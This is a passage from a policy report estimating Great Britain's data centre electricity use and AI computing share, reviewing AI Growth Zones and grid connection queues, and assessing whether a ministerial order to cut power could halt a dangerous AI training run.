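The best evidence on consumption comes from electricity meters. In the official statistical article *Data centre electricity consumption in Great Britain*, Shah (2026) matched meters by hand to 242 of the data centres on a list. These 242 used 4.5 TWh of grid electricity in 2024, about 2% of Great Britain's total electricity consumption. That is an average of 0.51 GW, about a quarter of the capacity connected a year later.

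NESO forecasts that data centres will use 5.4 TWh in 2026. That is an average of about 0.62 GW, or 31% of the 2 GW. The forecast is in line with recent growth. Consumption rose by 41% between 2020 and 2024, and two more years at the same rate would take it to about 5.3 TWh.

NESO's older figures were much too high. It put consumption in 2023 at 7.6 TWh, but metered consumption was 4.1 TWh. Shah explains that NESO had based its estimate on the sites' capacity and an assumption about how much of it they used. NESO later warned MPs that better information on utilisation might lower its forecasts. It used to forecast just over 20 TWh for 2030 but now forecasts 14.6 TWh for 2031. The average load of 44% implied by the older forecast may therefore also be too high, in which case backup diesel would last longer than it would at that load.

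The metered total leaves out enterprise data centres, which organisations run for their own use, such as a bank's server hall and possibly a university's. Shah could not find meters for 17 of the 259 data centres in scope, though these are unlikely to change the total much. An older official series put data centres in England and Wales at only 2.6 TWh in 2023 because it relied on software to match addresses. A few big sites use so much of the electricity that missing one or two can distort the total. Clark and colleagues cite a House of Lords statement from January 2025 that gives a share of around 2.5% of the UK's electricity, which is reasonably close to the metered 2% given the differences in scope.

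Three-quarters of data centre electricity consumption is in London and the South East. Data centres in Slough used 1.3 TWh in 2024, an average of about 150 MW and almost two-thirds of the electricity the town took from the grid. Those in neighbouring Hillingdon used 0.5 TWh, five times as much as in 2020. Data centres in Scotland used so little in 2023 that the rounded totals for Great Britain and for England and Wales are the same.

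The regional figures also show that capacity can be much higher than actual use. All the data centres in Wales and the South West together used 0.4 TWh in 2024, an average of about 46 MW. Even if Vantage's campus near Cardiff had used all of it, the campus would have averaged less than a third of its present capacity of about 150 MW, though part of the campus may have opened since then.

### AI machines with published details

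The largest public AI machine is Isambard-AI, which the University of Bristol runs for researchers. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining an AI processor with an ordinary one. Its designers put its power demand at under 5 MW. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, is older and much smaller.

| Machine | Location and operator | AI chips | Power | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | Bristol, University of Bristol | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | Under 5 MW | Research, with some access for companies |
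| Dawn | Cambridge, University of Cambridge | 1,024 Intel Max | About 0.6 MW for the chips alone | Research, with some access for companies |
| Nebius cluster | Surrey, in a rented data centre | 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra, as announced in 2025 | Perhaps 7 MW, judging by the chips | Rented out to customers |
| CoreWeave clusters | Crawley and London Docklands | Nvidia H200 and others, number unpublished | Unpublished | Rented out to customers |

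Isambard-AI and Dawn were the first machines in the AI Research Resource, a government programme that gives universities, companies and public bodies access to supercomputers. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reports that 43 universities have used the programme for 414 projects. The two machines had enough capacity to meet demand during the period that the government's consultants studied, but demand from start-ups has since begun to strain that capacity.

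Isambard-AI fell from eleventh in the ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers in November 2025 to fifteenth a year later, while Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. The ranking uses a test of scientific calculation, which is a poor measure of AI work, and many companies never enter their AI clusters. Isambard-AI therefore almost certainly ranks much lower than fifteenth among the world's AI machines.

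In January 2026 the government announced £36 million for a successor to Dawn, due that spring, with AMD chips and about six times the computing power. Edinburgh has long had a national supercomputer, ARCHER2, but it uses almost entirely ordinary processors and does little for AI. The government has promised a new supercomputer there, which adds nothing to the present total.

Commercial clusters are harder to count. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, said in January 2025 that its first two British sites were running. Nebius, a Dutch company in the same business, followed later that year. Microsoft promised in 2023 to bring more than 20,000 advanced AI chips to the United Kingdom by 2026, nearly four times as many as Isambard-AI has. There appears to be no public record of how many it has installed or where. Amazon and Google also have AI chips in their British data centres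 but do not say how many.

### Kilowatts per chip

Dividing Isambard-AI's 5 MW by its 5,448 chips gives about 0.92 kilowatts (kW) per chip, which includes a share of the power for the machine's storage and the network connecting the chips.

Isambard-AI is unusually efficient because it is new and liquid-cooled. The H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, and a standard Nvidia server with eight of them can draw up to 10.2 kW, or nearly 1.3 kW per chip before cooling. The newest chips draw more, at around 1.8 kW each, but do more than twice as much work as an H100.

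Analysts usually convert all AI chips into H100 equivalents, meaning the number of H100s that would do the same amount of work. A mixture of old and new machines draws roughly one kilowatt per H100 equivalent. This figure could be too high or too low by perhaps 50%, but the share of the electricity that goes to AI is more uncertain.

### How much of the electricity goes to AI

The machines with published chip counts, Isambard-AI, Dawn and the Nebius cluster, together draw about 15 MW at full power, including cooling. That is about 2% of the combined average power use of data centres. The real figure for AI must be well above 15 MW, because this estimate leaves out CoreWeave, Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

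The growth in data centres' electricity use since 2020 gives a rough maximum for how much AI uses. Data centres used 3.2 TWh in 2020, when hardly anyone in Britain was running large AI models. If NESO's forecast for 2026 is right, their annual use has since risen by 2.2 TWh, or about 250 MW on average. AI can hardly account for all of this growth, because businesses were also moving their own servers into rented and cloud data centres. AI chips may have replaced older equipment in some buildings without adding to the total, so AI could use more than 250 MW, but it would be surprising if it used much more.

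Around 100 MW seems the most reasonable guess within that range. Microsoft's 20,000 chips would use about 30 MW if they are all installed and busy. CoreWeave's two sites and the other cloud companies could plausibly account for most of the rest. At 100 MW, AI would use about a sixth of the electricity that British data centres consume. A confidential survey of a dozen companies would probably produce a much better estimate.

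An official estimate of demand suggests a far larger total. According to Salmon, the consultancy Technopolis estimated for the government that the United Kingdom needs the equivalent of 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year. That would take 3.8 to 4.6 million H100s running day and night. At 0.92 kW each, they would draw at least 3.5 GW, more than five times what all British data centres use and well above what those centres could draw at full capacity.

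The Technopolis figure therefore cannot describe computing that takes place in Britain. Data centres abroad surely meet some of the demand, since British companies can rent chips there as easily as at home. The estimate may also be too high. Technopolis found that national programmes meet about 15% of demand for advanced computing, but Isambard-AI and Dawn running non-stop could together provide only about 57 million chip-hours, less than 0.2% of the estimated 33 billion. The 15% comes from a survey that, as Technopolis acknowledges, probably over-represented users of the national machines.

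The same survey found that almost half of users had access to local or private clusters. Some of these will be in university basements and company offices, outside the official statistics on data centres. They are probably small, but a minister trying to find a particular model could not assume it was in a building listed as a data centre.

### Britain's share of the world's AI computing

By July 2026, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 60 of the largest AI data centres, with a combined capacity of about 12 million H100 equivalents (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). This was roughly 27% of the AI computing in use worldwide, which implies a world total of around 44 million. That total is approximate, partly because some of the sites are still under construction and it is unclear how Epoch AI counts their unfinished parts.

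| Assumption about AI in Great Britain | Average power | H100 equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the machines with published chip numbers | 15 MW | 15,000 | 0.03% |
| Best guess | 100 MW | 100,000 | 0.2% |
| All growth in data centre demand since 2020 | 250 MW | 250,000 | 0.6% |
| Every data centre doing nothing but AI | 620 MW | 620,000 | 1.4% |

The last row is deliberately unrealistic, since it would mean that no British data centre hosted a website or a bank's records, but it is useful because it does not depend on guessing the AI share. Doubling the efficiency of the chips would raise the figure in that row to only 2.8%. Chips draw less power when idle, so the number installed could be somewhat higher than an estimate based on average load. None of this changes the broad result that Great Britain very probably has less than 1% of the world's AI computing, while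 the United Kingdom produces about 3% of the world's economic output.

Individual sites abroad have more AI computing power than all of Great Britain. The sites on Epoch AI's list average a little under 200,000 H100 equivalents, about twice the best guess for Great Britain and more than thirty times Isambard-AI. Amazon said in October 2025 that Project Rainier, a group of American data centres based around a campus in Indiana, had nearly 500,000 of the company's Trainium2 chips. Each is less powerful than an H100, so together they are equivalent to perhaps 300,000 H100s.

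### Whether anyone trains frontier models in Britain

Frontier AI compute, the chips that train or run the most capable models, is an even smaller category, and Great Britain may well have none used for training.

Isambard-AI is much smaller than the clusters used to train frontier models. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, took about 31 million hours of H100 time to train, on up to 16,000 chips at once. Isambard-AI would need almost eight months to do the same work, even if all 414 projects stopped and no chip failed. That model is now far behind the frontier. In early 2025, xAI trained Grok 3 on a cluster of at least 100,000 chips in Memphis, Tennessee.

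A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs around 130 MW before cooling. According to Alexander's list, only Vantage's campus near Cardiff is big enough to hold one, and in 2024 it drew at most a third of that much power. A developer could split a training run between several smaller sites, as Google has done in the United States, but this requires very fast connections and a lot of careful engineering. Developers would have little reason to do this in Britain, since much larger sites are available elsewhere and large British businesses pay about twice the European median for electricity, according to Anthony at GridteamAI.

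A secret 100 MW training run would be hard to hide for long. Over a year it would use about 0.9 TWh, a sixth of what all British data centres use, and would stand out in the local electricity statistics. Those statistics might come too late to matter, since the next official estimates are due in 2027 and will cover 2025. The network operator supplying the site would notice the demand much sooner.

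British companies and universities certainly train smaller, specialised models. A few thousand chips are enough to adapt an existing model to a new task or to run experiments, and they would fit easily into one hall of an ordinary data centre. Some of these models could be dangerous in a narrow field such as biology even if their general capabilities are far behind the frontier.

### Where the leading labs run their models

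Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. Their staff can start and supervise a training run on chips in another country, so the offices are no evidence of where the computing takes place.

OpenAI is the best documented of the three. Microsoft has said that it trained GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, at its data centres in Iowa. OpenAI has since moved much of its work to a campus in Abilene, Texas, and said in 2025 that it was already training and running models there. Anthropic uses Project Rainier and has announced data centres of its own in Texas and New York. It also rents Google's AI chips, at sites that neither company has fully disclosed.

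Google publishes less about locations. Its technical reports say it trained the Gemini models on its own chips in several data centres, but don't name the data centres. The evidence that these are outside Britain is indirect. Kiziroglou, Mac Aonghusa and colleagues found in *UK Leadership in Digital Infrastructure* that Google had no very large British campus solely for its own use, and that much of the European capacity it keeps for itself is in Ireland and the Nordic countries. Google opened a data centre at Waltham Cross in Hertfordshire in September 2025, and said it would support services including Search, Maps and its cloud business. That could include running Gemini, but the data centre does not look like a site for training the next version, although Google has not ruled this out.

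There is good evidence that all three companies do most of their computing abroad, but we can only infer that they do no frontier training in Britain, because none of them appears to have said so. They quite possibly rent a few thousand chips from CoreWeave or Nebius for research without announcing it.

Britain is more likely to have some frontier computing for running finished models than for training new ones. Kiziroglou and colleagues list Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle as the main companies with large cloud data centres in the country. Microsoft has sold access to OpenAI's models from its British data centres, Amazon has offered Anthropic's Claude models through its London region, and Google has offered to process some Gemini requests entirely within the United Kingdom. Hospitals, banks and government departments often want their data processed in the country for legal reasons,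 or because it makes approval easier.

Customers can easily assume that data stored in Britain is also processed there. OpenAI began letting British business customers store their data in the United Kingdom in October 2025, but this does not guarantee that the model runs there. Amazon can also send a request from its London region to another country when the local chips are busy, unless the customer has chosen otherwise. Users of these services may get an answer from London, Dublin or Ohio, and usually cannot tell which.

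The companies do not publish how much British capacity they use to run frontier models. These models could account for most of the estimated 100 MW or only a few megawatts of it. Many more copies of the same models run abroad.

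## AI Growth Zones and the queue for new connections

Britain could have many times more AI computing by the mid-2030s if developers build even a modest part of what they have announced. The UK government is encouraging them through AI Growth Zones, areas it has chosen for very large data centres. But many announced sites have no electricity yet, and some will never get it. A minister could use a section 96 direction to cut off power only at sites that already have it, so announcements are a poor guide to what a direction could stop. The government may have more influence over a data centre before it connects, while the developer still needs its help.

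### The 500 MW test

Electricity is the main requirement for a zone. In April 2025, the UK government asked applicants to show that they had access to a connection of at least 500 MW or a clear plan to get one. 500 MW is about forty times the capacity of the average British data centre and a quarter of the capacity of all British data centres combined.

*The UK formalises pathway for AI Growth Zones designation*, a guide by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes the evidence applicants needed. They could provide either a letter from NESO or the transmission owner confirming a connection agreement, or technical documents for a credible power supply of their own. A zone could therefore qualify without depending on the grid, and a cut by the network operator would not affect such a zone. Applicants also needed at least 100 acres of land, a clear route to planning permission by 2028, and a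 written statement from the local water company confirming how much water it could provide.

Councils, mayors, data centre developers and energy firms can apply for zone status, and the UK government's *AI Growth Zones* guidance sets no closing date. About 200 local authorities had expressed interest by April 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *The UK government’s AI growth zones strategy*. Clark and colleagues counted five zones in late November 2026.

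### What zone status brings

At first, the government offered little help with the grid. Slaughter and May warned in 2025 that ministers had limited ability to speed up connections, and that bids relying on ministers to do so would probably fail. That November, ministers promised much more help in *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), a policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. They hoped to shorten the wait for power by up to five years.

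AI Growth Zones would get priority for grid capacity in two ways. NESO and the network companies could give a zone the capacity freed when another project left the queue, and could reserve future capacity at a particular connection point until the zone was ready to use it. The UK government's March 2026 consultation, *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand*, set out the rule changes this would need. Ministers would publish a list of strategically important projects, including the zones, and NESO would also favour those projects when it assessed new applications in batches.

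DSIT also wanted to let developers build their own high-voltage lines and substations where that would be faster. Under one model, the developer would hand the finished equipment to the network operator, and under another, the developer would keep it. The choice affects how section 96 applies, because after a handover the switches would be controlled by a licence holder that the minister could certainly direct.

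All data centre projects in the zones qualify for the Connections Accelerator Service, in which officials, Ofgem, NESO and the network companies look for ways to connect a site sooner. The service began as a pilot in December 2025 and does not guarantee an earlier connection date.

The electricity discounts are due to start in April 2027. Scottish wind farms sometimes generate more than the lines to the south can carry, and a data centre in Scotland can use some of the surplus. DSIT therefore promised discounts of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. It estimated that a 500 MW data centre would save up to £80 million a year. To save that much at the Scottish rate, the site would have to run at about 76% of its capacity on average. At 44%, the average implied by NESO's older forecast, it would save about £46 million.

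DSIT's list does not include Wales or Oxfordshire, so three of the five zones (Culham and the two in Wales) appear to get no discount.

The planning benefits also vary across Great Britain, because Scotland and Wales have their own planning systems. In England, DSIT promised to give the zones significant weight in national planning policy, protect their land from conflicting development, and pay for specialist planners to help councils. Ministers can also take over a planning application and decide it. English councils will keep all the growth in business rates from a zone for 25 years, which DSIT thought could bring in £5 million to £10 million a year per completed site.

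In *What even is an 'AI growth zone', anyway?*, O'Malley called the term a catchphrase that politicians use to show they are taking action. The promised benefits are more substantial than a catchphrase suggests, but the most valuable, priority for grid capacity, was still a proposal in March 2026.

### The five zones

If every zone reached 500 MW, together they would have 2.5 GW of capacity, more than all British data centres have now. It is hard to tell when that might happen, because neither DSIT's policy paper nor Computer Weekly's guide gives a grid connection date for any of the zones.

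In January 2025 the government chose Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, as the first zone. The plan was to start with 100 MW and grow to 500 MW, with some of the computing reserved for the public sector. The government and the Authority still had to find a private company to develop it. The first stage could draw as much power as all AI computing in Great Britain probably does now.

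The North East zone followed in September 2025, with two sites near Newcastle. One is Cobalt Park, a large office park that already had about 35 MW of data centre capacity, according to Computer Weekly. The other is near Blyth in Northumberland, where the American developer QTS plans a £10 billion campus. Clark and colleagues report that the campus could hold up to ten data centres and create 400 permanent jobs on site.

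Ministers announced both Welsh zones in November 2025. The North Wales zone covers sites in Anglesey and Gwynedd, where ministers promised 3,450 jobs in a statement published by the UK Parliament. The South Wales zone follows the M4 motorway between Newport and Bridgend, according to the Royal Geographical Society. Vantage's existing campus near Cardiff, with roughly 150 MW of capacity, is on or close to this stretch. South Wales therefore probably has the most working capacity of any zone, though much of it predates the zone.

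Lanarkshire in Scotland became the fifth zone in January 2026. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training, links the zone to the data centre operator DataVita and CoreWeave, and reports £8.2 billion of investment. Press reports in July 2025 had named a former steelworks on Teesside as another zone, but officials played down the reports.

By August 2026, construction was under way in Northumberland, South Wales and North Lanarkshire, according to the industry data firm Barbour ABI, but there is little evidence that any zone has added much AI computing yet. The capacity known to be in use at Cobalt Park and near Cardiff comes from older data centres.

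### Stargate UK

Cobalt Park was also the only named site for Stargate UK, the British branch of OpenAI's programme to build very large data centres. OpenAI, Nvidia and the British company Nscale announced it in September 2025. In *Introducing Stargate UK*, OpenAI said only that it would "explore" using up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026, and possibly 31,000 later. At about 1.8 kW per chip, 8,000 chips would draw roughly 14 MW and 31,000 would draw roughly 56 MW.

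OpenAI wanted the chips to run its models for public services, finance, research and national security, with no mention of training new ones. Even if the project had gone ahead in full, cutting its power would have interrupted service for British users but would not have affected the company's training in the United States.

OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026, saying it would go ahead when conditions such as regulation and energy costs were right (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs*, 2026). Computer Weekly reported that its concerns about regulation were mainly about copyright. In July, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company had apparently not visited a key site before announcing the project. Some later news reports say OpenAI has withdrawn, although the company itself said it was "pausing".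 There is no sign that Stargate UK has any chips running.

### Loughton

The best-documented example of the gap between announced and working capacity is outside the zones, in Loughton, Essex, on the edge of London. Nscale planned to turn an old scaffolding warehouse there into a £2 billion data centre and rent computing capacity to Microsoft. The two companies announced the deal in September 2025, during President Trump's state visit, and Keir Starmer, then prime minister, called the planned site the country's largest "sovereign" AI data centre.

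The site was to have 23,040 Nvidia GB300 chips and 50 MW of computing, with room to grow to 90 MW, according to *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026). That is more than four times as many chips as Isambard-AI has. Each GB300 is more than twice as powerful as an H100, so together they would equal at least 46,000 H100s. Great Britain probably has the equivalent of around 100,000 H100s in use, so the site could have increased the total by almost half.

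In March 2026 Nscale expected to open the site that year, but before the grid became a problem it moved the date to early 2027 to get newer Nvidia chips, according to Eastern Eye's *Microsoft-backed AI data centre faces opposition over power demands and bill fears*. Loughton Town Council asked the company to show that the site would not strain the local grid or raise residents' bills.

According to The Next Web's *Britain’s flagship AI data centre can’t get the power to switch on*, the Loughton site had planning permission and an agreed 90 MW grid connection by July 2026, but Nscale had learned that the power would not arrive in time for a 2027 opening. *Nscale’s £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays* (Pratty, 2026) reported that the company was talking to Bloom Energy, a Californian fuel cell maker. Fuel cells generate electricity on site, usually from natural gas, so a data centre that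 relied on them could keep running through a grid power cut.

News emerged in October that officials had told Nscale not to expect grid power until the 2030s. The Telegraph reported on 18 October that Microsoft had pulled out, and Microsoft confirmed it the next day, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026). The original report gave no reason for the decision, as Dina notes in *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO* (2026). Patrizio blames the grid delay, which is very plausible because Microsoft would have had to wait years to run the chips. Nscale blamed a "London-wide grid issue" and said it was still committed to the site and looking for other sources of power.

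Microsoft and Nscale have continued to build elsewhere. Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*, reports that their agreements are worth $44 billion up to 2033 and that they are working together in Norway, Portugal and the United States. A section 96 direction could not affect any of those sites, but building abroad can still be slow. Dina reports that Nscale's main Norwegian site was six months late, with only 6.4 MW of a planned 30 MW running.

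### The queue compared with the forecasts

Loughton had an agreed connection and a well-known customer, but many projects in the queue have much less. Offers to connect new demand of all kinds rose from 41 GW to 125 GW between November 2024 and June 2025, according to Ofgem figures that Ingham cites, and data centres accounted for at least 80 GW. By comparison, Great Britain's peak demand last winter was 45 GW.

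| What the figure covers | Capacity |
|---|---|
| All data centres connected now | About 2 GW |
| AI data centres the government thinks the country will need by 2030 | 6 GW |
| All data centres in 2036, in NESO's projection | 8.7 GW |
| Data centre projects in the connection queue in June 2025 | At least 80 GW |

The amount of data centre capacity in the queue is uncertain. The UK government's consultation puts it at about 50 GW of the transmission queue, across some 140 projects. The whole distribution queue was 29 GW, so data centres could account for at most about 79 GW across both queues. Ofgem's figure is higher, so Ofgem must have found more data centres in the transmission queue or counted them differently. On any of these figures, the data centre queue is many times larger than NESO's projection for 2036.

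Much of the queue is speculative. Until recently, a developer could hold a place cheaply without having a customer, and some projects may have applied in several places to see where they could connect first. The transmission queue grew by 460% in six months, a rate the government considered far beyond what the market or the network could support.

The government's 6 GW figure is an estimate of need, not a forecast. The Data Centre Covenant, an HM Treasury policy paper from October 2026, presents it as the AI capacity required to protect the national interest. Clark and colleagues describe the same figure as general data centre capacity, which would be a much easier target to meet because ordinary data centres would count towards it.

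NESO's forecasts suggest that the country will miss the 6 GW target if the target covers only AI data centres. NESO now expects all data centres to use 14.6 TWh in 2031, but 6 GW of AI data centres alone would use about 16 TWh if they ran at 31% of capacity, roughly the present average for the sector.

### Priority in the queue

The government can influence which data centres get built through their place in the queue. A large site may wait seven or eight years for a grid connection, according to Greenberg Traurig's *The New Race for Power*, so moving up or down the queue could decide whether a developer builds in Britain.

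In July 2026 Ofgem proposed a fee to discourage speculative projects. The developer of a large data centre would pay between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when it accepted a connection offer. For a 500 MW site, that is about £119 million to £356 million. The developer would get the money back when the site connected, but would lose it if the project left the queue early. Slaughter and May's *Pay to Stay* (2026) predicts that the fee and tougher deadlines will produce "an outright cull". The proposals would apply equally to safe and dangerous AI projects, and a rich AI company could afford the fee more easily than most developers.

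The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 gives ministers and Ofgem temporary powers to change licences, industry codes and individual connection agreements, and to reorder the queue. They can use these powers only to improve the process for managing connections. A minister who moved a company to the back of the queue because its models were dangerous would therefore probably be using the power for the wrong purpose under *Padfield*.

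The minister might find it easier to leave a project off the list of strategic projects. The developer would keep its ordinary place in the queue but lose the chance of an earlier connection, which could delay a British site by years. The company could still train the model abroad, and the decision would not affect computers already running.

### The Data Centre Covenant

The government can use the Covenant to ask for more in return for its help, because a "strategic" data centre must meet the Covenant's tests to qualify for additional support, including help getting a grid connection sooner.

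HM Treasury expects these sites to make credible commitments for the grid capacity they request, support security of supply and help make the electricity system more flexible. They should also agree an investment plan with the local community and report each year on their energy and water use. The annual report must cover participation in flexibility services, in which large users change their demand to help balance the grid. Officials could use the report to learn how readily a site can reduce its demand, but not which AI models it runs.

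The Covenant also commits the government to expanding AI computing in Britain. HM Treasury argues that the NHS, defence and other critical services cannot rely entirely on data centres overseas. If those services come to depend on British AI data centres, a minister will have more reason not to switch one off.

### Non-firm connections

A data centre with a firm connection can normally draw its full agreed power at any time, unless equipment fails or there is a wider emergency. If the connection is non-firm, the network operator can reduce the site's power under conditions set out in the connection agreement. Customers accept this because they can often connect before the operator has finished strengthening the network.

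Suppose a 100 MW data centre wants to connect to a substation that can spare only 60 MW on the coldest winter evenings. It might have to wait for another transformer to get a firm connection. With a non-firm connection, it could use 100 MW for most of the year and drop to 60 MW when the operator sent a signal. A controller on site typically receives the signal, and the operator can disconnect the data centre if it fails to reduce its load.

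At present, developers mostly choose such terms in return for a faster connection. The UK government has also considered requiring very large users such as data centres to offer a minimum amount of flexibility as a condition of connecting. The system operator could then limit their demand "during periods of network or system stress". In its consultation, the government promised to set clear limits and consider the effect on investment. The idea overlaps with the compulsory curtailment that Ofgem has been exploring.

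Non-firm connections could make a section 96 direction easier to carry out, because the operator would already have tested the controls and would know how quickly the site could reduce its load and how the grid would respond. In the example, though, the connection's ordinary terms would only bring the site down to 60 MW, so an AI company could keep its most important training run going, as it could with a percentage cut under the Energy Act 1976.

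### Agreeing a power to disconnect in advance

A connection agreement is a contract, so in principle it could let the network operator disconnect a data centre completely when the minister asked. Such a term would avoid several problems with section 96. The operator could use it without a civil emergency or any threat to electricity supplies. The agreement could settle in advance who would bear the losses, and a company that had accepted the term would find it harder to argue that the disconnection unfairly interfered with its property.

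The terms under discussion cover only stress on the electricity system, and a dangerous training run may put no unusual strain on the grid. To cover such a run, the agreement would need another trigger, such as a written notice from the minister after advice from AI specialists. Network companies are not equipped to judge whether a model is dangerous, and would probably refuse that responsibility.

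Imposing such a term would be difficult under present law. A clause about dangerous AI would not improve the process for managing connections, so the 2025 Act is unlikely to authorise it. A network company that added the clause on its own initiative would also have to explain why it applied to AI companies but not to other customers of the same size.

Ministers might have more success if they offered something in return. They could ask for a right to disconnect as part of the Covenant, or as a condition of the electricity discounts in the zones. A developer could turn down the help, whereas in *Congreve* the Home Office threatened to take away licences that people already had. A court might still object if Parliament had provided the help for an unrelated purpose, so it would be safer to write the condition into legislation, which DSIT's discounts depend on anyway.

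Backup power would limit what the right could achieve. A data centre that expects the operator to reduce its supply has good reason to buy larger batteries and generators, and could use them to keep its computers running through a disconnection. The agreement would therefore have to require the company to stop the computers, whatever was powering them. That would depend on the company's cooperation, or on officials being able to enter the building and check. If the company rented out its halls, its contracts with tenants would need to include the same requirement.

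Lenders would also want limits, because an unrestricted right for a minister to close a site could make a £10 billion campus very hard to finance. They might accept a right to disconnect the site for up to 72 hours, with compensation if the minister turned out to be wrong. That would give officials time to investigate, but they would need another legal power to keep the site disconnected for longer.

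New terms would not automatically apply to the data centres where today's AI computing takes place, because they are already connected. But if NESO's projection of 8.7 GW is right, about three-quarters of the capacity in 2036 will have connected after 2025. A condition introduced soon could cover much of that growth, while one introduced in the early 2030s would miss any large sites already connected.

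## What a cut would and would not stop

Cutting the power to a data centre stops its computers once the backup runs out. It does not delete the model or affect copies in other buildings. The effect of a direction therefore depends on how much of a company's computing is in Britain and how easily the company can move the work. Three cases show the range: a 50 MW site used only for AI, every AI site in Britain in 2030 if developers build the government's 6 GW, and a lab with its staff in London and its chips abroad.

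### The three cases in numbers

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the server power of Nvidia's GB300 at 1,944 watts per chip and typically adds 14% for other computing equipment. At the resulting 2.2 kW or so per chip, 50 MW of computing equipment could include about 22,500 chips, almost as many as Nscale planned for Loughton. Epoch AI counts a chip of this generation as roughly 2.5 H100s. The 6 GW row below also allows a sixth of the power for cooling and the rest of the building.

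| Case | Chips that stop | H100 equivalents | Share of one lab's computing | Share of the world's AI computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 50 MW AI site | 22,500 | 57,000 | 3% to 5% | 0.1% to 0.4% |
| All British AI sites in 2030, at 6 GW | 2.3 million, if they are like today's | 5.7 million | Depends on who rents them | Perhaps 3% to 7% |
| Lab with staff in London and chips abroad | None | None | None | None |

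The lab shares for the 50 MW site assume that a single large lab rents all of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. OpenAI's total had quadrupled in a year, so the same site would probably be a smaller share of any of these labs' computing capacity now.

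That site's share of the world total is given as a range because estimates of the total vary. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100 equivalents were running at the end of 2025. The figure of 44 million for July 2026 is more recent but may include unfinished sites.

### One 50 MW site

The minister would most likely direct the regional distribution operator, or National Grid if the site took its power from the transmission system. The direction would have to cover every line to the site, including any normally unused. In October 2026 a Google data centre in London lost its main supply and then its batteries. According to Google Cloud (2026), it had two main feeds and a standby connection, and staff restored power through the standby 54 minutes after the batteries ran out. If a direction left out a line like that, the site could be running again within an hour.

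The computing would stop within minutes if the site had only batteries, probably after a few days if it had full diesel tanks, and perhaps not at all if it ran on gas.

A large lab would still have at least 95% of its computing and could choose which work to reduce. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its computing for research and development, including training, and the other half to run models for users. A lab with a similar split could take chips from less urgent experiments to keep its most important training run going. The cut would slow the lab a little overall but might not delay the model that worried the minister.

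A cut would have a much greater effect on a small company that rented all its computing from the affected data centre. Such a company could still be worth stopping, because 57,000 H100 equivalents could in theory repeat the training of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model in a little over three weeks.

### Every AI site in 2030

Six gigawatts could mean twelve 500 MW sites or five hundred of average size. The minister would have to direct every network operator serving them, and probably NESO as well, to coordinate the switching. At full load, the sites would draw power equal to 13% of last winter's peak demand. Disconnecting them all at once could cause blackouts, so NESO would want to do it in stages.

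Backup power would run out at different times, and some sites with their own turbines would keep running. After a week, the minister might have stopped most of the 6 GW but not all of it.

Electricity is a better guide than chip numbers to Britain's share of the world total in 2030, because chips will have changed by then. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would draw about 30 GW at full power, including cooling. Modern Power Systems reports that the International Energy Agency expects electricity demand from AI to triple by 2030. Tripling 30 GW gives 90 GW, and 6 GW in Britain would be about 7% of that.

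The true share could well be lower. The IEA forecasts electricity use, which may grow at a different rate from capacity, and its forecast looks cautious compared with the growth in OpenAI's power capacity, which tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. If the world had 200 GW of AI capacity in 2030, Britain's 6 GW would be 3% of it. The 6 GW is also far more than NESO's forecasts imply, so this case is close to the most a direction could achieve.

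At least 93% of the world's AI computing would keep running. Labs would lose a useful amount of capacity, but all the leading models would still be available from other countries.

### A lab with its chips abroad

Google DeepMind is probably the closest real example. The minister could direct the network operator that supplied its offices to cut them off. The offices would lose power, but no AI chips would stop, because the training runs are in other countries. Staff would go home with their laptops, and colleagues abroad could supervise the runs in the meantime.

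The lab might have some chips in Britain. If it rented 4,000 GB300s there, about as many as in the Nebius cluster in Surrey, a cut could stop computing power equivalent to 10,000 H100s. That is about 0.6% of what Google DeepMind was using at the end of 2025.

An AI lab that rents computing from a British company may still be using chips abroad. In August 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend $45 billion over six years on computing from the British company Nscale, according to Dina, but Nscale's main site is in Norway. Epoch AI estimates that one campus in Indiana had about 40% of Anthropic's computing at the end of 2025, so an American official with a similar power could disrupt Anthropic far more than a British minister could.

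### What an interruption does to a training run

Developers expect training runs to stop unexpectedly because something often breaks in a cluster of thousands of chips. Meta recorded 419 failures while training its largest Llama 3.1 model, according to *Checkmate* (2025). The software therefore regularly saves the run's progress in a set of files called a checkpoint. According to *LayerCheck* (2026), a checkpoint contains the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the running averages that guide the adjustments, the settings, and the state of the random number generator. With those files and the training data, a developer can resume training from the point where the checkpoint was saved.

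*FFTrainer* (2025) reports that large training runs typically save a checkpoint every 30 minutes. A sudden stop comes on average halfway between checkpoints, so the run loses about 15 minutes of work. On Meta's cluster of 16,000 chips, that was about 4,096 chip-hours per failure. Epoch AI notes that many training runs now last more than 100 days, and 15 minutes is about 0.01% of such a run.

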